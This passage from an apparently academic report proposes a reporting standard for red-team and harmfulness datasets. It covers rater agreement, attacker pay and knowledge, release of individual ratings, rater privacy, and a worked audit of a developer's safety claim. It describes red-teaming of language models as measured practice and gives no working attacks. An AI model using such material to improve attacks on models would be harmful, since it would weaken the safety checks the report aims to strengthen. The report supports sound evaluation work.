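Labels for facial expressions were much less stable across rater pools from Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur, Budapest and a mixed international group. Inel and colleagues attribute this to the raters' different backgrounds. But each video had only two raters per round, so chance probably accounts for part of the instability.

The longest gap was about 20 years, between ratings of how closely 353 pairs of words are related. The old scores had rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with newer ones, while two newer rounds had a rank correlation of 0.95 with each other. A few pairs changed a lot, such as "Maradona" and "football", which scored far lower in the newer rounds. The newer raters also came from a different platform, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of using different people. Inviting some of the original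 raters back would help separate the two.

The power analysis is harder to use. Its recommended number of raters is about 90 for each of the two datasets with 20 items, 14 for one with 59 items, and six for one with 969. Inel and colleagues interpret the high numbers as signs of subjective tasks or raters who need more training. A simpler explanation is that alpha varies more when calculated from only 20 items, whoever the raters are. One of the two small datasets had fairly high agreement, yet its recommended number was still at least 85. These results therefore don't show that every red-team response requires dozens of ratings.

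Rank correlation can also miss changes in harm labels. If every rater became stricter by the same amount, the responses would stay in the same order while many labels moved from safe to harmful, so a project should count label changes too. Re-rating a random 200 of 5,000 responses would cost about 4% as much as a full second round. If 20 labels changed, the project would estimate that 10% of labels in the whole dataset had changed, give or take about four percentage points. Some of those labels might have changed even the next day, so the project would need a repeat soon after the first round for comparison before attributing the changes to the passage of time.

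### Requirements, and how people fill in the forms

Conferences and data hosts have mostly encouraged documentation instead of requiring it. McMillan-Major and colleagues report that the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track recommended it in 2021 and 2022 and let authors choose among datasheets, data statements and data nutrition labels. Jain and colleagues reported in 2024 that the hosting site Hugging Face "encourage[s]" cards modelled on datasheets, and that Kaggle, another host, allows users to upload similar information.

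Conferences revise their rules every year, so a dataset submitted in 2026 may face stricter ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) recommended that organisations admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet, which suggests that some do not yet require one. Even under this requirement, an author could say nothing about raters' expertise or agreement. The ACL's experience with its checklist suggests that compulsory forms may also change little by themselves.

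The best evidence on how people fill in the forms comes from Pushkarna and colleagues, who watched more than 18 people produce Data Cards. Many started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template. This saved time but left copied answers that were wrong for the new dataset, and errors in the original card spread to the copies. People also deleted questions they considered irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer.

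An auditor can learn almost nothing from "N/A" under rater training, because it could mean that no training took place, that nobody remembers, or that the company won't say. Separate options for "none", "unknown" and "withheld" would fix this with almost no extra work. The readers Pushkarna and colleagues consulted wanted this kind of distinction and considered known gaps as important as known facts.

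These observations come from one company and don't include counts, so they can't show how common such mistakes are elsewhere. Díaz, Dev and colleagues, in *SoUnD Framework*, cite other research that calls current documentation practice "largely ad hoc and myopic in nature". Part of the problem is the effort that thorough documentation takes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets for three popular datasets but uses a much shorter form for the others, citing the work that full datasheets would require.

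Review can help if the reviewers have a clear task. The first reviewers of Data Cards made comments that were too vague to help authors much. They gave more useful advice once they had to rate a card on five qualities, cite evidence for each rating and suggest a next step. One card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels in an image dataset were "unknown". The reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable, and their questions led to a discussion of when raters should choose that label.

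### What the templates miss about attacks

Most templates assume that the people involved are describing or labelling material, whereas red teamers are trying to defeat a system. An auditor of a red-team dataset needs five further facts that no template asks for directly:

| What an auditor needs to know | Closest existing question | What an honest answer could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked and who rated, described separately | Data statements separate speakers from annotators | The attackers' skill, and whether the same people did both jobs |
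| How many attempts each red teamer made | Data Cards ask for the total number of annotators | Whether a few people made most of the attacks |
| What red teamers knew about the model | CrowdWorkSheets ask for the exact instructions | Earlier practice, or knowledge of attacks that had already worked |
| How pay depended on output | Datasheets and CrowdWorkSheets ask about pay | Whether it came per hour, per attack or per success |
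| Which version of the harm policy applied | CrowdWorkSheets ask which changes in definitions would matter | The version behind each label |

"Crowdworkers" would accurately describe both the attackers and the reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, but it wouldn't show that they did different jobs. Data Cards treat writing data as a kind of annotation and allow each kind to be described separately. A project could therefore list attackers and reviewers as two groups, although the template doesn't prompt it to.

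Reporting the average number of attempts per red teamer isn't enough, because it would hide the few prolific red teamers who dominate a dataset like Anthropic's. Listing each person's attack count under an anonymous code would show this imbalance without identifying anyone.

The value of a failed attack as evidence of safety depends on what the attackers knew about the model. Suppose two equally skilled teams attack the same chatbot and both fail. One team starts with no information about the chatbot, while the other knows that a separate program screens its answers and has a list of tricks that worked last month. The second team's failure would be much better evidence of safety, even though both teams could give identical answers about their demographics, pay and training.

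Pay affects which attacks people try and which ones reach the dataset. Paying per set of conversations, as Anthropic did, rewards speed. In a contest that pays only for successes, participants may never submit their failed attempts, and without them nobody can calculate a success rate.

The rules for judging harm can change during a project, as they did for BeaverTails. Labels from before and after such a change reflect different rules, and an auditor can separate them only if each label has a date or version number. A version number would also help with HarmBench, which draws on usage policies that AI companies can rewrite.

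Red-team projects probably don't need a sixth template to record these facts. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposed adding a few questions to the existing datasheet form to fill a similar gap in its coverage of security.

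## A minimum reporting standard for red-team and harmfulness datasets

To audit a safety claim, an outsider needs a short provenance record and the individual ratings behind the labels. Existing proposals cover much of this. For any human labeling task, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the raters' recruitment, pay, training, expertise and language proficiency, along with quality control, the guidelines, and the numbers of raters, items and ratings per item. Wan and colleagues want red-teaming papers to state their criterion for harm. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges dataset makers to publish each rater's labels, preferably anonymously. These proposals give less guidance on documenting the people who write the attacks.

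The instructions those people receive can change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found 13 ways in which instructions differ, including length, examples, definitions of harm and time limits. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises, one of them Anthropic's 2022 project, to name different risks in more or less detail. A language model followed the 45 resulting versions to make a total of 22,500 attacks on five other models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when the instructions defined it.

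The finding about detail is stronger because the researchers varied the detail themselves. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which differ in many other ways. Also, the attackers were language models, and people may follow instructions less literally. But the study is enough reason to publish the exact text, which takes almost no effort.

### The core record

The table lists what every dataset should report. "New" marks details that the proposals named in the table don't request. The reasons for including those details are the biases and dataset histories described earlier.

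| Entry | What to state | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | The rule for judging harm, its version number, and what counts as one attempt | Wan and colleagues; the version number is new |
| Instructions | The exact text for red teamers and for raters | Feffer and colleagues; Díaz and colleagues |
| Recruitment and pay | The source of each group, the amount, and whether pay was per hour, attack or success | Kunilovskaya and colleagues; the basis of pay is new |
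| People | The number of red teamers, the number of raters, and how many did both jobs | Kunilovskaya and colleagues for raters; the overlap is new |
| Attack conditions | Time, tools, attempts per request, and what red teamers knew about the model | Feffer and colleagues for time and access; the rest is new |
| Ratings per item | The number, and the share of items with only one rating | Kunilovskaya and colleagues; the share is new |
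| Contribution | How many attacks or ratings each person produced | New |
| Training and screening | The content, the pass mark and the share who passed | Kunilovskaya and colleagues; the pass mark and share are new |
| Agreement | A chance-corrected statistic for each category of harm, with a confidence interval | McCaslin and colleagues for the statistic; the categories are new |
| Disagreements and filtering | The rule for the final label, and which people or ratings the project removed and why | Kunilovskaya and colleagues; the reasons are new |
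| Inherited material | The source dataset and each item's original identifier | Data statements; the identifiers are new |

Each entry should allow the answers "none", "unknown" and "withheld". A project with only 20 items in some category can report vote counts instead of a kappa, which would be too uncertain to help with so few items.

### Entries for particular kinds of harm

For subjective harms such as insults, readers also need to know the raters' backgrounds. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest reporting age, gender, nationality and political orientation where relevant, but warn against pressing authors to collect sensitive data they don't need. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) similarly points out that more information about raters can be irrelevant and may violate their privacy. A sensible rule is to collect only what someone could use to test the labels. For a dataset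 about insults to Muslims, for example, the raters' religion is more useful than their age.

For technical harms, the record should state each expert's field, experience and any relevant test results, and the released data should show which items each expert rated.

For automated judges, Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the model version, the prompt and the cutoff for a successful attack, and checking the judge against a small human-labelled sample. The project should publish the results separately for each model it compares.

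*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) meets many of these requirements in a few paragraphs. The dataset consists of labelled sentences from the reasoning that language models write before they answer harmful requests, and the paper names the older dataset that supplied this reasoning. Kakkar and colleagues tested 12 candidate annotators and chose the eight who scored above 60%. Two groups of four labelled 691 sentences between them, and a majority vote decided the final labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other.

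Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled all 56,931 sentences, so the two kappas apply only to the human labellers, who labelled about 1% as many sentences. As one check on Claude, the researchers report that its mix of labels was close to the mix in the human sample. A better check would compare Claude's labels with the human ones sentence by sentence, using sentences that were not examples in Claude's prompt.

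### The data to release

The data fit in three linked files:

- The attack file has a row for each attempt, with an item code, the text of the attack and response, the category of harm, the target model and version, the red teamer's code, the attempt number, and the source and original identifier of any inherited text.
- The rating file has a row for each rating before any merging, with the item code, the rater's code, the rating, the version of the harm definition, and a note if the project later discarded the rating. Verdicts from automated judges go in the same file, under a code for each judge.
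- The people file has a row for each red teamer and rater, with the person's code, role and recruitment source, and any background or expertise that the record requires.

Readers can work out the final labels from the rating file, but not the reverse. Keeping each rater's code the same across items also prevents overconfidence. In one simulation based on DICES, Pandita and colleagues compared the accuracy of two models using 5,000 ratings. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, was 0.045 when they kept track of each rater across items and 0.019 when they did not.

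The codes must be random. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) explains that Amazon used the same identifier for a person's Mechanical Turk account and other Amazon services, so searching the web for a worker's identifier could lead to their product reviews and then to their name. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about faces, avoids this by replacing Amazon's identifiers with random ones. It also includes the raters' age, nationality, ancestry and gender, published with their consent.

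### Three levels of access

Not everyone should see all three files in full.

| Level | Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The record, attacks and responses that are safe to publish, and individual ratings under random codes |
| Vetted researchers | People who agree not to identify anyone and whose institution answers for them | Background and expertise linked to each code, and moderately hazardous transcripts |
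| Auditor only | An independent auditor bound by confidentiality | Proof of qualifications, names where necessary, detailed weapons rubrics and the most hazardous transcripts |

The closest precedent for the third level is the confidential attestation that McCaslin and colleagues recommend for sensitive details in model reports. The middle level is new to these proposals. Some projects will need only the first level. DICES, for example, is public and includes detailed demographics about each rater, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue.

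The strongest objection to releasing ratings person by person is that someone may identify the raters. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) and Díaz and colleagues both warn of this. *Putting Privacy to the Test* (Jansen, Ulmann et al., 2026) offers some evidence on how well safeguards work. In a study of 12 privacy experts from a freelancing platform, the researchers replaced participants' personal codewords with random numbers, then had colleagues try to identify the participants.

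The first colleague searched the platform for people with unusual characteristics and found the full names of four of the 12. Those four had listed the study as work experience on their public profiles. The colleague could then link their names to their ages, education and performance in the study. In response, the researchers grouped countries into regions, separated the demographics from the answers, and published only summaries of the demographics.

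A second colleague spent about eight hours on the new version and identified two people because one document still listed countries. The colleague could not link either person to their answers with certainty. The researchers then removed the countries and the times of participation. They report no third attempt, so the final version is untested.

Random codes therefore failed to protect a third of the participants. Separating demographics from answers helped most, but it would also prevent an auditor from reweighting groups of raters. That is the main reason for keeping the link between demographics and answers at the second level. The experiment also suggests marking ratings with the version of the harm definition instead of a timestamp, because the second colleague had used timestamps to guess people's time zones.

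Red-team data carry a further risk because the attacks are samples of a person's writing, which could help identify them. The second colleague in Jansen and colleagues' study tried to match writing styles with public profiles and could make only tentative guesses. But the busiest workers in Anthropic's dataset each have a code attached to 600 conversations, which gives anyone trying this much more text to work with. Projects should warn red teamers about this risk before they start, and could use new codes for each dataset so that nobody can use them to follow a person from one dataset to the next.

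A common safeguard is to publish a combination of characteristics only if at least five people share it. The project must count people, not rows. *WELD* (2025), a dataset of emotions in a small workplace team, reports that its smallest group had eight members. But the characteristics defining each group included the person's own code, so the eight were records of one person. In Anthropic's survey of its red teamers, only two ethnic groups had at least five members, with 94 white respondents and 10 Black ones. A minimum of five would hide everyone else, including groups whose views an auditor might most want to examine. For groups this small, the auditor can run the reweighting confidentially.

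Security is a weaker reason to withhold most of the record. Feffer and colleagues found that some projects withhold their instructions to prevent misuse. That is reasonable for a set of working attacks, but the risk of misuse doesn't justify withholding the number of red teamers or the hours they worked. None of these sources tests how well vetted access or confidential attestation works for red-team data.

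### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer reports that attacks on its new model succeed 10% of the time, down from 20% for the old one, and says it has halved the risk. The same 60 red teamers attacked both models. Against each model, they made 1,000 attempts to draw out insults and 1,000 to get help with fraud. A majority of three raters decided whether each attempt had succeeded. For each model, the success rate was the same for insults and fraud.

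The auditor first merges the ratings again, using the developer's rule. If this doesn't give 20% and 10%, the developer has to explain why before the audit continues. The auditor then recomputes agreement and finds a kappa of 0.40 for insults and 0.65 for fraud. The raters had a detailed written rule for fraud but gave their own views on insults, so the auditor treats the two separately.

Next, the auditor drops the five most prolific contributors, who made half of the attempts in each category. Without them, the rates are 18% and 12%. Perhaps the developer had fixed the tricks those five preferred. The smaller gap shows that the claim depends heavily on them, but it is not necessarily more accurate, since they may also have been the best attackers.

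For insults, the auditor reweights the raters to match the model's users. Suppose women are under-represented among the raters and flag more responses. The new weights then raise the rates to 22% and 14%.

For fraud, professional investigators label a random sample of each model's answers without seeing the raters' labels. They find that the raters caught 74% of the old model's harmful answers but only 54% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model's are subtler. The raters' specificity is 96% for both models. The correction formula given earlier raises the rate of harmful answers from 18% to 20% for the old model and from 12% to 16% for the new one.

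| Stage | Insults, old model | Insults, new model | Fraud, old model | Fraud, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Without the five busiest red teamers | 18% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| After reweighting the raters | 22% | 14% | – | – |
| After the expert check | – | – | 20% | 16% |

The fraud result no longer supports the claim, because with 500 attempts left on each model, the 95% margin of error on the four-point gap is about 7.5 points. That margin doesn't account for uncertainty about the raters' error rates, which Lee and colleagues include in their confidence intervals.

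The result for insults is stronger. The gap is eight points, and the margin is 4.7 if all attempts are independent. If the remaining 55 red teamers contributed about equally and the intraclass correlation is 0.20, which is high, the margin grows to 7.7, still smaller than the gap. The developer can therefore say that the new model produced fewer insults when these people attacked it, as judged by raters weighted to match its users. It can't say that it halved the risk, or that the new model gives less help with fraud.

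An auditor can correct an automated judge's verdicts in the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of answers labelled by both an expert and the judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but ignores the harm the judge missed. For the new model's fraud answers, it would give 8.6% instead of 16%. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success.

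### The record for Anthropic's 2022 dataset

Ganguli and colleagues published enough to fill in most of the core record:

| Entry | What Anthropic published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | None, by choice | – |
| Instructions | Screenshots for red teamers and reviewers | – |
| Recruitment and pay | Mechanical Turk, paid per five conversations; Upwork, at least $20 an hour | – |
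| People | 324 red teamers | A clear number of reviewers, and whether any of them were also red teamers |
| Attack conditions | About four turns, with two replies to choose from at each; red teamers did not know which model they faced | Time spent on each attack |
| Ratings per item | One, by the attacker; three more for a sample of 1,000 attacks | – |
| Contribution | A code for each red teamer | Codes for reviewers |
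| Training and screening | A list of example topics | Any training or screening test |
| Agreement | Fleiss' kappa for the whole sample | Kappa by topic, and confidence intervals |
| Disagreements and filtering | The program that removed possible personal information | How many conversations it removed |
| Inherited material | None; the attacks were new | – |

An outsider can recompute the 35% success rate with a different cutoff or without the most prolific red teamers. They can also reweight the red teamers by platform, but not by demographic group, because the survey was anonymous. Experts could re-rate the public transcripts, but they would first need a definition of harm. The 35% figure supports only the claim that red teamers judged about a third of their own attacks successful.

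The largest gap is that the reviewers' individual ratings are unpublished. According to Anthropic's datasheet, the company kept the raw data, so the ratings may still exist. But Anthropic had told the reviewers only that it might release aggregate statistics. Kappa by topic is an aggregate statistic, so Anthropic could publish it now for topics with enough attacks. Publishing each reviewer's ratings would go further than the reviewers were told, even if random codes identified the reviewers. A new project can avoid this problem by asking reviewers for permission before the work starts.

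### What it would cost

Projects already have most of the facts in the record. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains that the company's red teamers document their findings, usually in a set format, so adding a code and an attempt number should take little extra work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

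The expert check is the expensive part. If three experts each spend eight minutes on each of 500 responses, the work takes 200 hours, or $20,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. By comparison, Anthropic paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000 and put the total cost of its dataset, including engineering and computing, at least ten times higher. A small academic team that cannot afford the check could publish the other entries, mark the raters' error rates as unknown, and avoid ranking models that differ by a few points.

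Automated labelling can free some money for expert checks, so a tight budget is a poor reason to leave an automated judge unchecked. Kakkar and colleagues paid $22.38 for Claude to label all 56,931 sentences, far less than even a modest expert check would have cost.

### Whether people would fill it in honestly

Requiring a form can achieve little beyond neat answers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) warns that red teaming could become a stamp of approval, with companies reporting that they did it but not what they found or fixed. Medical journals have used reporting checklists for much longer, with mixed results. According to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors*, clinical trial reports improve modestly when journals endorse the CONSORT reporting guidelines, but remain incomplete.

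Results for ARRIVE, a similar checklist for animal experiments, are no better. The *European Society of Sexual Medicine consensus statement* cites a study in which requiring a completed checklist at submission did not improve compliance. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018. Only 18 said that they complied with ARRIVE, and none came close to full compliance. Three had attached a completed checklist, but there were contradictions between the checklists and the papers. The paper also cites a more encouraging result from ten Nature journals, where reporting improved more than at comparable journals after a checklist became compulsory.

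Specific questions should help. McCaslin and colleagues asked about the question writers' experience in the subject and deliberately avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how its test was developed. They also had five people score two model reports with a draft of the standard, then used the feedback to clarify its wording. A red-team record could go through the same trial before any conference adopts it.

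Released data are a stronger safeguard because readers can use them to check the answers. An author can tick "high agreement" without measuring it, but anyone with the ratings can calculate kappa and find that a reported 0.8 is really 0.4. Readers can also check the number of raters, each person's share of the attacks, and the rule for merging ratings. Instructions, training and expertise are harder to check this way, so auditors should spend most of their time on those. Someone could still invent the ratings, and probably only an auditor with access to payment records or to the raters would find out.

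Checking whether a record is complete could be fairly cheap. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that coding 41 papers by hand cost about €6,300, or roughly €150 each. Gemini coded 1,603 papers for €8,300, about €5 each, with accuracy close to that of a single human coder. A conference could use a model to find missing entries and pay people to examine the doubtful ones. It could test whether this works by checking a random half of its submissions. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, used this design at a medical journal with only 24 manuscripts, sending half to a researcher who knew the reporting guidelines well.
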